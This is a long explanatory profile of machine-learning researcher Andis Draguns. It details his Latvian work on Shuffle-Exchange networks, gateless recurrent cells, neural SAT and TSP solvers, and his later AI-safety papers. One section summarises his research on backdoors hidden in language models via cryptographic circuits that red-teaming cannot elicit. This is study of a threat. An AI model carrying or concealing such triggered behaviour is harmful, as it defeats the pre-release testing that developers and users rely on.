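# Andis Draguns: from neural algorithms research in Latvia to AI safety

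## Career, institutions and collaborators

Andis Draguns is a machine-learning researcher whose first papers, on neural networks for algorithmic problems, came from the Institute of Mathematics and Computer Science of the University of Latvia (IMCS UL) in Riga. In 2024 he began to publish on the reliability and safety of language models. His bibliography, *Andis Draguns*, which draws on the computer-science index DBLP, lists eight works from 2021 to 2025, one of them twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper. Four date from his years of algorithmic research in Riga, and the other four are on language models and AI agents.

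A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. It learns the rule it follows through training rather than having a person write it. The training procedure runs the network on many examples, measures how bad each output is with a formula called the loss function, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the loss. A language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Nearly all language models use the transformer design. Its central operation, attention, compares every element of a sequence with every other, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. Draguns's first published paper was an attempt to avoid this growth in computation. Most of his later work is about how transformers go wrong rather than how to redesign them.

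### The group in Riga

Draguns joined research that was already several years old. Kārlis Freivalds, a computer scientist at IMCS UL, spoke about learning algorithms with deep neural networks at the University of Latvia's annual conference in February 2017, according to a publication list from one of the institute's laboratories. In such work, a network is meant to learn a procedure, such as sorting, from examples alone, whereas a programmer would normally write out the steps. A paper on the same subject by Freivalds and a colleague, R. Liepiņš, won a best-paper award at a workshop in Stockholm in 2018. Between 2017 and 2021, Freivalds also co-authored work on detecting logos in images, sorting television streams by genre, recognising faces for media companies and modelling how genes regulate one another.

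Emīls Ozoliņš was Freivalds's closest collaborator on algorithms. In 2019 they and Agris Šostaks, also of IMCS UL, presented the Neural Shuffle-Exchange network at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The network processes a sequence without comparing every pair of elements. *Matrix Shuffle-Exchange Networks for Hard 2D Tasks* (Ozoliņš, Freivalds and Šostaks, 2020), released in June 2020, introduced a version for two-dimensional data, with Ozoliņš leading the work. Draguns was not an author of either paper, but by then he was already working with all three.

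The earliest dated record of Draguns is a talk on neural network architectures for long sequences, given on 7 February 2020 at the university's annual conference. Ozoliņš was listed first and Draguns second, followed by Freivalds, Šostaks and Matīss Apinis. *Residual Shuffle-Exchange Networks for Fast Processing of Long Sequences* (2021), the resulting paper, reworked the 2019 design. The same five people published it at AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence, this time with Draguns listed first. By convention, the first author of a machine learning paper is usually the person who did the largest share of the work, but the citation includes no statement of who did what.

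On 12 February 2021 the group gave three talks in one session, all co-authored by Draguns, Ozoliņš, Freivalds, E. Gaile and R. Zakovskis. Ozoliņš was first author of the talk on a network for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true or false values that make a logical formula true. Sergejs Kozlovičs was a sixth author on that talk. Zakovskis was first author of the second, on a more efficient unit for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. Gaile was first author of the third, on approximate solutions to the travelling salesman problem (TSP), the task of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities.

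All three became papers. The SAT work was released as a preprint in June 2021 and presented at a conference in Padua in July 2022. The travelling-salesman paper appeared in the proceedings of a 2022 conference on the Greek island of Milos. The paper on recurrent networks was released as a preprint in August 2021 and published in a proceedings volume in 2023. The publication dates therefore make this stage look later and more spread out than it was. Judging by the talks, Draguns was working on all three problems by early 2021, and the 2023 paper isn't evidence that he was still working on recurrent networks that year.

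On 11 February 2022, Draguns was one of ten authors of a talk from Riga on quantum key distribution, a subject unrelated to neural networks. In this technique, two parties build a shared secret key by exchanging quantum states, and they can detect an eavesdropper because eavesdropping disturbs the states. The talk reported performance tests of such systems on existing communication networks. Several of his co-authors, including J. Vīksna and E. Kalniņa, later published more on the subject, but Draguns's name is not on those papers. There is no documented connection between the talk and his 2024 paper on language models, although that paper has the word "cryptographic" in its title. Testing key-distribution equipment on a network also takes rather different skills from designing circuits inside a model.

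By 2022 Freivalds had moved to the Institute of Electronics and Computer Science (EDI, after its Latvian initials), also in Riga, whose website lists the 2021 paper with Draguns among his publications. He kept working with Draguns for a while after the move, and both he and Ozoliņš co-wrote all four papers from Draguns's years of research on neural algorithms. The laboratory's list has no entry after 2023 that either of them shares with Draguns. Freivalds and Ozoliņš continued without him, writing a 2023 paper on factoring whole numbers with a diffusion model, a kind of network that starts from noise and refines it step by step.

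### Degrees and funding

Draguns has no documented degree or thesis. The DBLP-derived bibliography has a category for doctoral theses but lists none under his name. This is weak evidence that he has not written a thesis, because such indexes miss many theses and rarely cover bachelor's or master's work.

The University of Latvia's repository holds two Latvian-language works that closely match the group's research. *Mūzikas nošu atpazīšana ar neironu tīkliem* ("Recognising musical notes with neural networks") proposes a network based on the Shuffle-Exchange design and reports the best result up to then on MusicNet, a standard collection of recordings for testing music transcription. *Jaukšanas-Apmaiņas tīkli* ("Shuffle-Exchange networks") introduces three related architectures, including the Residual Shuffle-Exchange network, and tests them on tasks ranging from algorithms to Sudoku. The author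 and date fields are blank in both records. At least five people worked on these networks in Riga, so the subject matter alone doesn't show who wrote either work.

Two grants from the Latvian Council of Science, the country's public research funder, are connected to his work. The first, project lzp-2018/1-0327, was titled "Deep machine learning of algorithms". The council's list of the project's results, *Projekta Izp-2018/1-0327 rezultāti*, includes two papers with Draguns as an author, the 2021 AAAI paper and the 2023 paper on recurrent networks. The list is a poor guide to the project's productivity, because 28 of its 32 entries are chapters by unrelated researchers from the same proceedings volume as the 2023 paper. The second grant, lzp-2021/1-0479, appears in the acknowledgments of a 2024 paper on language models.

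### The move to AI safety

AI safety is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the field works on alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what its designers intend. Draguns's first dated work in this area is from February 2024, when Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, examined why a model that predicts experts well may still act badly when someone uses its predictions to choose actions. The paper has five authors at five institutions:

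- Raymond Douglas, SERI MATS
- Jacek Karwowski, University of Oxford
- Chan Bae, University of California, Berkeley
- Andis Draguns, IMCS UL
- Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind

This paper lists SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, as an affiliation only for Douglas. Draguns co-wrote the paper with Douglas, but neither it nor the next paper indicates that Draguns took part in the programme.

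Draguns's other paper with Douglas, *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding* (Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak, 2024), proposed a way to keep a language model on its intended task when the prompt also suggests another. Douglas now appears as independent, Draguns is still at IMCS UL, and the third author, Tomáš Gavenčiak, is at Charles University in Prague. This version of the text mentions a test of a model "as of September 2024", so Draguns's Latvian affiliation lasted at least into that autumn. The bibliography lists the paper under an earlier title, *Mitigating the Problem of Strong Priors in LMs with Context Extrapolation*.

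In the acknowledgments, Douglas and Draguns thank the Schelling Residency for providing a research environment, but they don't say when they were there or for how long. They also credit the Latvian Council of Science with partly supporting Draguns's work on the paper through project lzp-2021/1-0479. Draguns therefore took up research on language models while he was still affiliated with IMCS UL and partly funded by Latvian public money.

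None of Draguns's co-authors from Riga appears on any of his three 2024 papers. His new collaborators were an international group with existing connections. The acknowledgments also thank Ethan Perez for discussing the initial ideas and Gavin Leech for comments on the draft. Perez was the last author of a large 2023 paper on inverse scaling, the tendency of models to get worse at certain tasks as they grow. Three of the four task sets in the prior-aware decoding paper came from the collection behind that work. Andrew Gritsevskiy, another of the 2023 paper's many authors, became Draguns's co-author later in 2024.

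Douglas and colleagues used a consumer graphics card for small experiments and rented a more powerful one for larger ones. They accessed several of OpenAI's models through the company's public interface. Work of this kind doesn't require a post at a large laboratory, which may help explain how someone at a mathematics institute in Riga could enter the field without first changing employer. However, an affiliation line shows only which institution an author wished to credit, not whether he held a full-time post there or spent most of his time in Riga.

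### The NeurIPS paper and after

Draguns's most prominent safety paper is *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), which he wrote with Gritsevskiy and other colleagues and which NeurIPS accepted for its main conference track. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has hidden in a model and that only a particular input triggers. Before releasing a model, developers look for unwanted behaviour partly by red-teaming, which means searching for inputs that make the model misbehave. Draguns and his colleagues found that developers cannot rely on pre-release testing, including red-teaming, to reveal every planted behaviour.

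Draguns wrote the conference paper with Gritsevskiy, Sumeet Ramesh Motwani and Christian Schroeder de Witt. He is first author for the second time, after the 2021 AAAI paper. Schroeder de Witt is listed last, where machine-learning papers commonly put the senior author. Their poster session was on 13 December 2024. The preprint from earlier that year has a slightly longer title, *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*.

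Oddly, the paper is missing from the Riga laboratory's publication list, even though it appeared in the main track of NeurIPS. LUMII's list has entries for 2024 and 2025 and includes the group's 2019 NeurIPS paper, but its last item with Draguns's name is the 2023 paper on recurrent networks. The two papers with Douglas are also missing, but that is less surprising, because the bibliography lists them as preprints and the list's 2024 entries are all indexed, peer-reviewed publications. Draguns may have done the work for the main-track paper outside the laboratory, or the page may be out of date.

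The latest entry in his bibliography, *REAL: Benchmarking Autonomous Agents on Deterministic Simulations of Real Websites*, is from April 2025. It presents a benchmark, a fixed set of 112 tasks for comparing web agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out errands in a browser. Testing these agents on live websites is awkward because pages change from week to week and an agent that presses the wrong button may place a real order. REAL uses replicas of real websites, which avoid both problems. The replicas are also deterministic, meaning that the same action always produces the same result, so two agents can face exactly the same conditions.

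REAL differs somewhat from the other safety-related papers because a benchmark of this kind mainly measures whether agents can do the job. It continues an interest in agents dating back to the February 2024 paper, though that earlier work used small models and simple games. REAL is the latest entry in the bibliography, and no post or affiliation is documented for Draguns in 2025 or 2026. The last institution that a dated text links him to is still IMCS UL, in autumn 2024.

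## Processing long sequences without attention

Draguns's first published paper improved a network that three of his co-authors had introduced in 2019 to avoid attention's pairwise comparisons. In *Neural Shuffle-Exchange Networks*, Freivalds, Ozoliņš and Šostaks (2019) borrowed a more efficient way to connect distant elements from computer networking. Linking many senders directly to many receivers is too expensive, so engineers can instead pass each message through several layers of small switches.

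### From switches to a neural network

A Shuffle-Exchange network alternates between switch layers and shuffle layers. A switch layer divides the sequence into adjacent pairs, and a switch for each pair either swaps its two elements or leaves them in place. A shuffle layer then moves each element to a new position, found by writing its current position in binary and moving the first digit to the end. In a sequence of eight, the element at position 101 (five) moves to 011 (three). Cutting a deck of cards in half and interleaving the halves perfectly has the same effect.

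The positions in a pair differ only in their last binary digit, so a swap changes only that digit. The shuffle then moves a different digit into last place, where the next switch can change it. To move an element from 000 to 111, a swap takes it to 001 and a shuffle to 010. Another swap takes it to 011, another shuffle to 110, and a last swap to 111. Eight positions need three switch layers because their addresses have three digits, and 1,024 positions need ten.

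This is enough to send any one element to any position, but two elements may need the same link at the same time. Engineers avoid such conflicts by adding a mirror image of the network in which the digits rotate the other way, so that 011 goes to 101. The combined network, called a Beneš network, can produce any rearrangement of its inputs.

Freivalds and colleagues kept this wiring but replaced each switch with a Switch Unit, a small neural network with two inputs and two outputs. Each element is now a list of *m* numbers, usually 192 or 384, and a unit can combine its two inputs as well as pass them on. The shuffles stay fixed, so all the learning happens in the units. A Shuffle-Exchange network and its mirror image form a Beneš block. The Riga group's models mostly used one or two blocks, followed by a final switch layer.

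For a sequence of 1,024 elements, attention makes 1,024 × 1,024 comparisons, or about a million. One Beneš block with its final layer has 19 switch layers of 512 units each, so it applies a unit 9,728 times. If the sequence doubles to 2,048 elements, attention needs about 4.2 million comparisons, four times as many. The block needs 21 layers of 1,024 units, or 21,504 applications, about 2.2 times as many. In general, for a sequence of length *n*, the number of comparisons in attention grows with *n*², and the number of unit applications in the block grows with *n* log *n*.

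However, with 192 numbers per element, a comparison takes 192 multiplications, while applying the unit in the 2021 paper takes about 590,000. At 1,024 elements, a single attention layer therefore needs less arithmetic than a Beneš block, and the block needs less only at tens of thousands of elements. A whole transformer stacks many attention layers, so the block starts to need less arithmetic than a transformer at a shorter sequence length.

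All the units in one half of a block share the same learned numbers, so the same trained network can handle a longer input by repeating its layers more times. This matters for learning algorithms, because a network that has learned to add short numbers should also be able to add long ones. Freivalds and colleagues trained their network on sequences of up to 64 symbols and tested it on sequences of 512. It got about 98% of the output symbols right in addition and about 95% in sorting. It learned multiplication only for the lengths it had trained on. The researchers suggested that there may be no simple multiplication algorithm that runs in *n* log *n* time for the network to find.

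### The residual unit

The 2019 Switch Unit used gates. A gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that a network computes from its current input and multiplies by other values to control how much of each gets through. Freivalds and colleagues modelled theirs on the Gated Recurrent Unit (GRU), a common component of recurrent networks. Reset gates controlled which parts of the two inputs went into newly computed values. An update gate then blended the new values with a default, which copied half of each element's numbers unchanged and swapped the other half with its neighbour's. The researchers also tried replacing the unit with two ordinary layers, but the gated version did better, especially on multiplication.

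Draguns, Ozoliņš and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Shuffle-Exchange Network for Fast Processing of Long Sequences*, the paper that appeared at AAAI in 2021, found a unit without gates that worked better. They started from residual networks, in which each layer carries its input forward and adds a learned correction to it. The unit has four steps:

- **i = [i₁, i₂]** joins the two input elements into one list of 2*m* numbers.
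- **g = GELU(LayerNorm(Z i))** multiplies the list by a matrix of learned weights, Z, to get 4*m* numbers. LayerNorm rescales them to a standard size, and GELU is a smooth function that brings strongly negative values close to zero.
- **c = W g + B** uses a second learned matrix, W, to return to 2*m* numbers and adds a learned offset, B.
- **[o₁, o₂] = σ(S) ⊙ i + h ⊙ c** adds the scaled input to the scaled correction and splits the sum into two output elements. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying number by number, and σ squeezes the learned values S into the range from 0 to 1.

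The constant h is about 0.11, and σ(S) starts at 0.9, so an untrained unit mostly copies its input. This keeps signals at a steady size as they pass through dozens of layers. S changes during training and is then fixed, whereas a gate's values depend on the input. When Draguns and colleagues removed either the residual connection or LayerNorm, the network did badly on multiplication. The ordinary layers had probably done worse in 2019 because they lacked these two features.

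### What the experiments found

The residual network's clearest gain was in learning multiplication. On sequences of length 64, it reached near-zero error in about 20,000 training steps, compared with 200,000 for the 2019 network, and each step was about four times faster. The two networks learned addition and sorting at a similar pace. After training on lengths up to 64, the residual network still did very well on these two tasks at length 256, but slightly worse than the 2019 network on longer inputs. On multiplication, it did reasonably well on inputs up to twice the training length, but not beyond, while the 2019 network failed even at twice the length.

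LAMBADA is a test of predicting a missing word in passages from novels, chosen so that a reader needs the whole passage to guess it. The Riga models picked their answer from the words already in the passage, so they could score at most 81%, the share of passages that contain the answer. The network by Draguns and colleagues scored 54.34%, 2.1 points more than the 2019 network and 1.7 points less than the Universal Transformer, a model that uses attention. All the passages fit into 256 elements, so the test is little evidence of how well the network handles long inputs.

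The residual network had 11 million parameters, or learned numbers, against 33 million for its predecessor. Most of this difference seems to come from counting different parts of the networks. By the equations in the two papers, a unit has 16*m*² weights in either design. The 2019 total of 33 million includes a table that turns words into lists of numbers, and Freivalds and colleagues put the size of such a table at 23 million parameters. Without it, about 10 million remain. The units of the residual network account for all of its 11 million parameters, so that total cannot include a table of that size.

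GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had already passed both. Draguns and colleagues listed its LAMBADA score as 86.4%, about the same as people's. GPT-3 had about 16,000 times as many parameters as their model and had trained on a huge amount of text.

Their best result against other researchers' systems was on MusicNet, a collection of 330 classical recordings with a label for every note. The task is to identify from the raw sound wave which notes are sounding at a given moment. The residual network reached an average precision of 78.02%, a measure that is higher when a system finds more of the right notes and adds fewer wrong ones. The previous best was 77.3%, from a system with hand-designed sound filters. The group also trained the network to predict the notes at other points in the recording. Without this addition it scored 76.84%, below the previous best.

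The network processed 8,192 audio samples at a time. That is a long sequence for attention, but only about three-quarters of a second of music, too short to contain a repeated melody. Larger windows always improved accuracy, although the gains beyond this size were small.

Draguns and colleagues also processed a sequence of 2 million symbols in 3.97 seconds on one graphics card. They put convolutional layers in front of the network to shorten the sequence by combining neighbouring elements before it reaches the first switch. The 2019 network could already process 2 million symbols in about 5 seconds, using a small model for addition. Both figures measure only speed. The residual network's accuracy tests on algorithms stopped at a length of about 4,000, so there is no evidence that it could make good use of information spread over millions of symbols.

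### A recurrent cell without gates

The same group then proposed a recurrent network without gates, the Residual Recurrent Unit (RRU), in *Gates Are Not What You Need in RNNs* (Zakovskis, Draguns and colleagues, 2023). As a recurrent network reads a sequence, it updates a state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory. The computation it needs grows only in proportion to the sequence's length, but all the information it retains has to fit into the state. The usual designs, the GRU and the LSTM (long short-term memory), use gates to control what the state keeps, and most researchers thought these gates were essential.

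At each step, the RRU combines the new element with the old state, passes the result through one or more ordinary layers and computes a candidate, c, for the new state. It then updates the state with a formula much like the last line of the residual Switch Unit:

h₍t₎ = σ(S) ⊙ h₍t−1₎ + Z ⊙ c

Here h₍t₎ is the state after step *t*, while S and Z are lists of learned scaling factors. Z starts at zero, so at first the cell only carries its old state forward. S sets how fast each number in the state fades. Neither depends on the input once training ends, so they aren't gates. Zakovskis and colleagues acknowledged that this makes forgetting less flexible than with a forget gate, which can respond to the latest input, but they argued that the candidate can compensate.

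They compared the RRU on 11 tasks with the GRU, the LSTM and the Mogrifier LSTM, a newer design with extra gates. The RRU performed best on nine. The table shows five of the tasks, including the two where it did not perform best.

| Task and measure | RRU | GRU | LSTM | Mogrifier LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word, Penn Treebank (perplexity, lower is better) | 102.56 | 122.21 | 140.35 | 126.88 |
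| Next notes, Nottingham tunes (prediction loss, lower is better) | 2.92 | 3.22 | 3.25 | 3.28 |
| Next character, enwik8 (bits per character, lower is better) | 1.37 | 1.53 | 1.49 | 1.36 |
| Sentiment of film reviews, IMDB (% correct) | 87.20 | 87.04 | 85.89 | 86.23 |
| Handwritten digits with scrambled pixels (% correct) | 97.67 | 98.68 | 97.39 | 97.81 |

The evidence is strongest on the four music collections and on word prediction, where the group searched for the best settings for every cell and the RRU performed best each time. On five other tasks they could run each cell only once, without such a search, so a lead as small as the one on film reviews could be due to chance.

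The conference paper describes the cells as having equal numbers of parameters, but they didn't in the tasks with a full search. The preprint, *Gates are not what you need in RNNs* (Zakovskis, Draguns and colleagues, 2021), gives the sizes the search picked for word prediction: 25.9 million parameters for the RRU, 14.2 million for the LSTM and 10 million for the GRU. The search could choose up to 30 million for any of them, so the RRU's larger size may not have been an unfair advantage. The Mogrifier LSTM had 24.2 million and still did much worse than the RRU.

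The RRU could do without gates on these tasks, but it still needed a way to forget old information. When the group fixed the scale on the old state at 1, so that the state never faded, the error on predicting characters rose from 1.32 to 2.25 bits per character.

### What became of the alternatives

Nearly all large language models still use attention, but many now use it in only some of their layers. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) classified 58 model releases by how they handle context. The number that mixed mechanisms rose from none of six in 2022 and 2023 to nine of 25 in 2024 and 2025, and 17 of 27 in 2026, up to late September. Some of these hybrids combine attention over the whole text with attention over a short window. Others add recurrent layers. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has three for every attention layer. All 11 leading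 open-weight models that Tan and colleagues compared could still look up individual earlier tokens, which a purely recurrent model can't do because it compresses the past into its state.

Language models without attention are rare. Among the 101 language model entries in LLM Architecture Gallery's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, only xLSTM 7B has no attention layers. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that Mamba, Hyena and RWKV, well-known designs meant to replace attention, stayed below 15 billion parameters.

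The gallery has no category for Shuffle-Exchange networks. One likely reason is that a Beneš block mixes every position with every other, including later ones, while a language model has to predict each token from the earlier ones alone. A transformer can do this by blocking attention to later positions, but a Beneš block has no equally simple modification. The Riga group tested its networks on tasks where the whole input is available from the start.

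Gates have also remained useful. Linear attention is a variant of attention that needs less compute and keeps a running summary of the text, much like a recurrent network's state. Its early versions had no gates and were poor at picking out particular tokens. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), later versions recovered some of this ability, partly by adding gates that depend on the input, and gave strong results in large language models. The RRU's results came from much smaller networks, so this doesn't contradict them, but designers of large models have mostly used gates.

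## Training networks to solve logic and routing problems

The networks in the previous section mostly learned from examples with known answers. A short program can generate any number of these for addition or sorting. But satisfiability and travelling salesman problems may take a long search to solve, and a problem can have several correct answers when the training example shows only one. In two papers from 2022, Draguns and his co-authors in Riga wrote unsupervised losses, which score a proposed answer against the problem itself, so a network can train on problems that nobody has solved.

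### A loss for logical formulas

Researchers usually write a SAT problem as a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins variables, or their negations, with "or". Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, use this small example:

(not x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or not x₃) and (x₁ or x₃)

Setting all three variables to true satisfies the formula. Every solution has x₂ true, because if x₂ were false, the first two clauses would force x₁ and x₃ to be false too, and the third clause would fail. Three variables allow only eight combinations, but every extra variable doubles that number, and no known method is fast on every formula.

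Training needs a loss that responds to small changes, whereas a variable that is either true or false can only jump. The Riga group's loss therefore accepts any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true) for each variable. The score of a clause c is

V(c) = 1 − ∏(1 − xᵢ) · ∏ xⱼ

The first product covers the unnegated variables in the clause, and the second covers the negated ones. If each variable were independently true with probability x, V would be the probability that the clause is true. The loss is the sum of −log V(c) over all clauses. It is zero when V(c) is 1 for every clause and grows without limit as V(c) approaches 0 for any clause.

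With all three variables at 0.5, each clause in the example scores 0.75 and the loss is 0.86. Raising x₂ to 0.9 lifts the first two clauses to 0.95 and cuts the loss to 0.39, while lowering x₂ to 0.1 increases the loss to 1.48. The slope of the loss shows which way to move x₂ without trial and error. It is −1.33 at the starting point, so increasing x₂ reduces the loss. The slopes for x₁ and x₃ are zero there, because raising either variable improves one clause's score and reduces another's equally. Once x₂ is at 0.9, both of those slopes become −0.56, so raising x₁ and x₃ also reduces the loss and moves towards the solution with all three variables true.

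### Feedback while solving

A network normally uses its loss only during training. The main idea of QuerySAT, the SAT solver that the group presented in Padua, is that the network can also compute its loss while working on a new formula, because this loss doesn't require a known solution. Ozoliņš was the first author and Draguns the third.

QuerySAT is a graph neural network, which stores a list of numbers for each node of a graph and repeatedly updates it using the lists of neighbouring nodes. Here the nodes stand for variables and clauses, with links between each clause and the variables in it. QuerySAT works in rounds, each with three steps:

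1. The first part of the network turns the current state into a query, which is a trial value for every variable.
2. The loss formula gives the query's loss and, optionally, its slope for each variable.
3. The second part uses this feedback to update the state and output a proposed solution.

Training then applies the same loss to the proposed solution. The query and the solution are separate outputs, so a query can be useful for what it reveals even if it is a poor solution.

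The group proved that queries let the network extract a lot of information about a formula. A query of only 0s and 1s reveals just whether that assignment works, but fractional values reveal more. If every clause has three different variables, all set to 0.5, each clause scores 0.875 and the total loss gives the number of clauses. If x₁ then rises to 0.9, clauses with x₁ score 0.975 and clauses with its negation score 0.775, so the change in the loss reveals how many there are of each. With suitably chosen values and unlimited precision, a single query could identify the entire formula.

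This is of limited use because computers round their numbers and the network already receives the formula as input. Solving a formula also takes much more than knowing it, so the case for queries depends mainly on experiments.

### How QuerySAT compares

*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018) introduced NeuroSAT, the neural baseline the Riga group used. Its training examples were labeled with only one bit, whether the formula had a solution, but the solution itself could almost always be decoded from the network's internal numbers. In the group's tests, QuerySAT beat NeuroSAT on a wide range of SAT tasks.

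In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the loss from that of the queries by training both networks with QuerySAT's loss, on random formulas of up to 256 variables. They also ran two classical methods, simulated annealing and Focused Metropolis Search. Both flip one variable at a time and sometimes accept a flip that breaks more clauses, to avoid getting stuck. Focused Metropolis Search picks its variables only from clauses that are currently false. The table gives the percentage of solvable formulas each method solved, for formulas with three and four variables per clause.

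| Method | 3-SAT | 4-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT, with QuerySAT's loss | 84.5 | 47.5 |
| QuerySAT | 92.4 | 66.6 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8 | 82.6 |
| Focused Metropolis Search | 99.98 | 95.2 |

Queries clearly helped, especially on the harder 4-SAT formulas. The loss also helped, as NeuroSAT did much better when trained with it than when trained to reproduce a classical solver's solutions. Even with both of the group's ideas, the resulting solver is still weaker than fairly simple classical methods.

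QuerySAT's disadvantage grows with formula size. Random 3-SAT formulas are almost always unsolvable above 4.27 clauses per variable, and random 4-SAT formulas above 9.93. Skenderi and colleagues estimated that, on very large formulas, QuerySAT stops finding solutions at about 4.1 clauses per variable for 3-SAT and 9.1 for 4-SAT, compared with 4.2 and 9.8 for Focused Metropolis Search. On formulas with 1,024 variables, QuerySAT took an average of 134 seconds for 3-SAT and 323 for 4-SAT, while Focused Metropolis Search took 1.8 and 3.8. These runs used an ordinary processor, and QuerySAT would probably be faster on a graphics card.

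QuerySAT did worse on graph colouring, the problem of giving linked nodes different colours. Skenderi and colleagues translated colouring problems into SAT, and QuerySAT solved 63% of the solvable ones with three colours and 39% with five. A network designed for colouring solved 92% and 69%. The original code didn't work on these problems, so the researchers wrote their own version, which may have affected the result.

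None of the methods in the table can prove that a formula has no solution, whereas complete solvers can, by searching systematically and learning a new clause from each dead end. In 2025, Mojžíšek and colleagues found that neural solvers still could not compete with the best classical ones. They also looked inside trained networks related to NeuroSAT and found a process much like adjusting fractional values to satisfy more and more clauses, which QuerySAT's loss makes explicit.

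Another approach puts a network inside a classical solver to help choose what to try next. *GraphBench* (2025) notes that such hybrids keep the classical solver's guarantees and may run faster. A bad suggestion from the network can waste time but can't produce a wrong answer.

### Turning a tour into a loss

The group took a similar approach to the travelling salesman problem in *Unsupervised Training for Neural TSP Solver* (Gaile, Draguns and colleagues, 2022). Gaile and colleagues knew of no notable earlier neural network that learned to produce whole tours without supervision or rewards. The Latvian grant that funded the paper later supported Draguns's work on language models.

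They started from a standard integer program for the TSP, which minimises a quantity subject to constraints on whole numbers. For every ordered pair of cities, xᵢⱼ is 1 if the tour goes straight from city i to city j, and 0 otherwise. The quantity to minimise is the length of the tour, which is the sum of all cᵢⱼ · xᵢⱼ, where cᵢⱼ is the distance from city i to city j. The tour has to enter and leave every city once.

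These two rules still allow separate loops, such as two loops of three cities each when there are six cities. A third rule prevents this by requiring that, for every group of cities smaller than the whole set, the values on the links leaving the group add up to at least 1. In the example, that sum is 0 for each loop.

Gaile and colleagues relaxed the program by letting each xᵢⱼ take any value between 0 and 1, and they replaced the strict rules with penalties:

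L = 5 · length + Σ(1 − out)² + Σ(1 − in)² + Σ(1 − cut)²

Here "out" is the sum of the values on the links leaving a city, "in" is the sum on the links entering it, and "cut" is the sum on the links leaving a group. The last term covers only groups that break the third rule.

The procedure starts with no links and adds them one at a time, from the highest value to the lowest. Whenever a link joins two separate groups, the procedure checks the merged group. It stops when two groups remain, so for 50 cities it makes 48 checks, whereas checking every possible group would take about 10¹⁵. This order first finds the groups with strong links inside them, which are the most likely to be cut off from the rest.

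Gaile and colleagues wrote that, with suitable weights, the lowest point of the loss is the shortest valid tour. With squared penalties, this can only be approximately true. Reducing one of the tour's links by a tiny amount δ saves length in proportion to δ but adds a penalty proportional only to δ², so the minimum always breaks the rules slightly. This does little harm in practice because the final step always produces a valid tour.

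The graph neural network outputs a table with a value between 0 and 1 for every possible link. It updates its information about each link with nearly the same residual formula as the group's Residual Recurrent Unit. A simple procedure turns the table into a tour by starting at a random city, repeatedly following the highest-valued link to an unvisited city, and finally returning to the start. For asymmetric problems, where the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A, adding a little random noise during training improved results. Noise changes values near 0.5 much more than values near 0 or 1, so it pushes the network towards clear decisions.

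### The routing results

The group compared supervised, reinforcement and unsupervised learning. The supervised network learned from solved examples, while the reinforcement learning network built tours city by city and learned from their lengths. The unsupervised network differed from the supervised one only in its loss. The table shows the percentage by which the average tour was longer than the best one, over 1,280 test problems of each kind. Cities were random points in a square in the Euclidean problems, and every distance was a random number between 0 and 1 in the asymmetric ones.

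| Method | Euclidean, 20 cities | Euclidean, 50 cities | Asymmetric, 20 cities | Asymmetric, 50 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.2 | 4.9 | 17.6 | 83.4 |
| Reinforcement | 2.8 | 8.0 | 534.8 | 1,439.0 |
| Unsupervised | 1.3 | 11.4 | 20.6 | 32.7 |
| Always go to the cheapest next city | 17.6 | 22.8 | 91.2 | 145.3 |
| Random tour | 187.0 | 371.9 | 556.2 | 1,492.1 |

The description "comparable to reinforcement learning" is fair for Euclidean problems, where the unsupervised network did better with 20 cities and worse with 50. Its training also lacked the large swings of reinforcement learning.

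The win on asymmetric problems is less impressive than it looks, because the reinforcement-learning network did barely better than random tours. Gaile and colleagues attributed this to the part of the network that had to compress the whole cost table into descriptions of single cities, and they noted that more complex designs could handle this. Their experiment therefore shows a weakness of one network design and provides little evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

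The comparison with supervised learning on asymmetric 50-city problems is more informative because only the loss differed. The unsupervised network's tours were 33% too long, compared with 83% for the supervised network. The paper's text describes supervised learning as superior in every experiment, but its table contradicts this.

The group also tested whether the network was necessary by minimising the loss for each problem separately, without the network. On Euclidean problems with 20 cities, this gave tours 6.7% longer than optimal, compared with 1.3% for the network, and took about seven hours for the 1,280 problems instead of three seconds. The loss has many local minima, where every small change increases it even though a better solution exists elsewhere. The network seems to avoid some of them because it was trained on many problems.

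### Routing networks since 2022

Neural solvers now handle far larger problems. *GELD* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined a network with conventional heuristics to produce tours of up to 744,710 cities. *Edge-aware Decoding for Neural Asymmetric Routing* (Liang, Chen and Zhang, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a network on asymmetric problems with 100 cities. Its tours were 0.63% longer than those of LKH-3, a leading classical program, at that size and 2.73% longer at 1,000 cities. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2022, because the distances between cities may have been generated differently. Still, reinforcement learning can clearly work on asymmetric problems when the network is suited to them.

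Liang and colleagues reported that their network was faster than LKH-3 on smaller problems but slower on larger ones. On 1,000 test problems of 100 cities each, the network took about three seconds and the quickest LKH-3 setting took about a minute. With 1,000 cities per problem, the network took 43 minutes and LKH-3 took 22.

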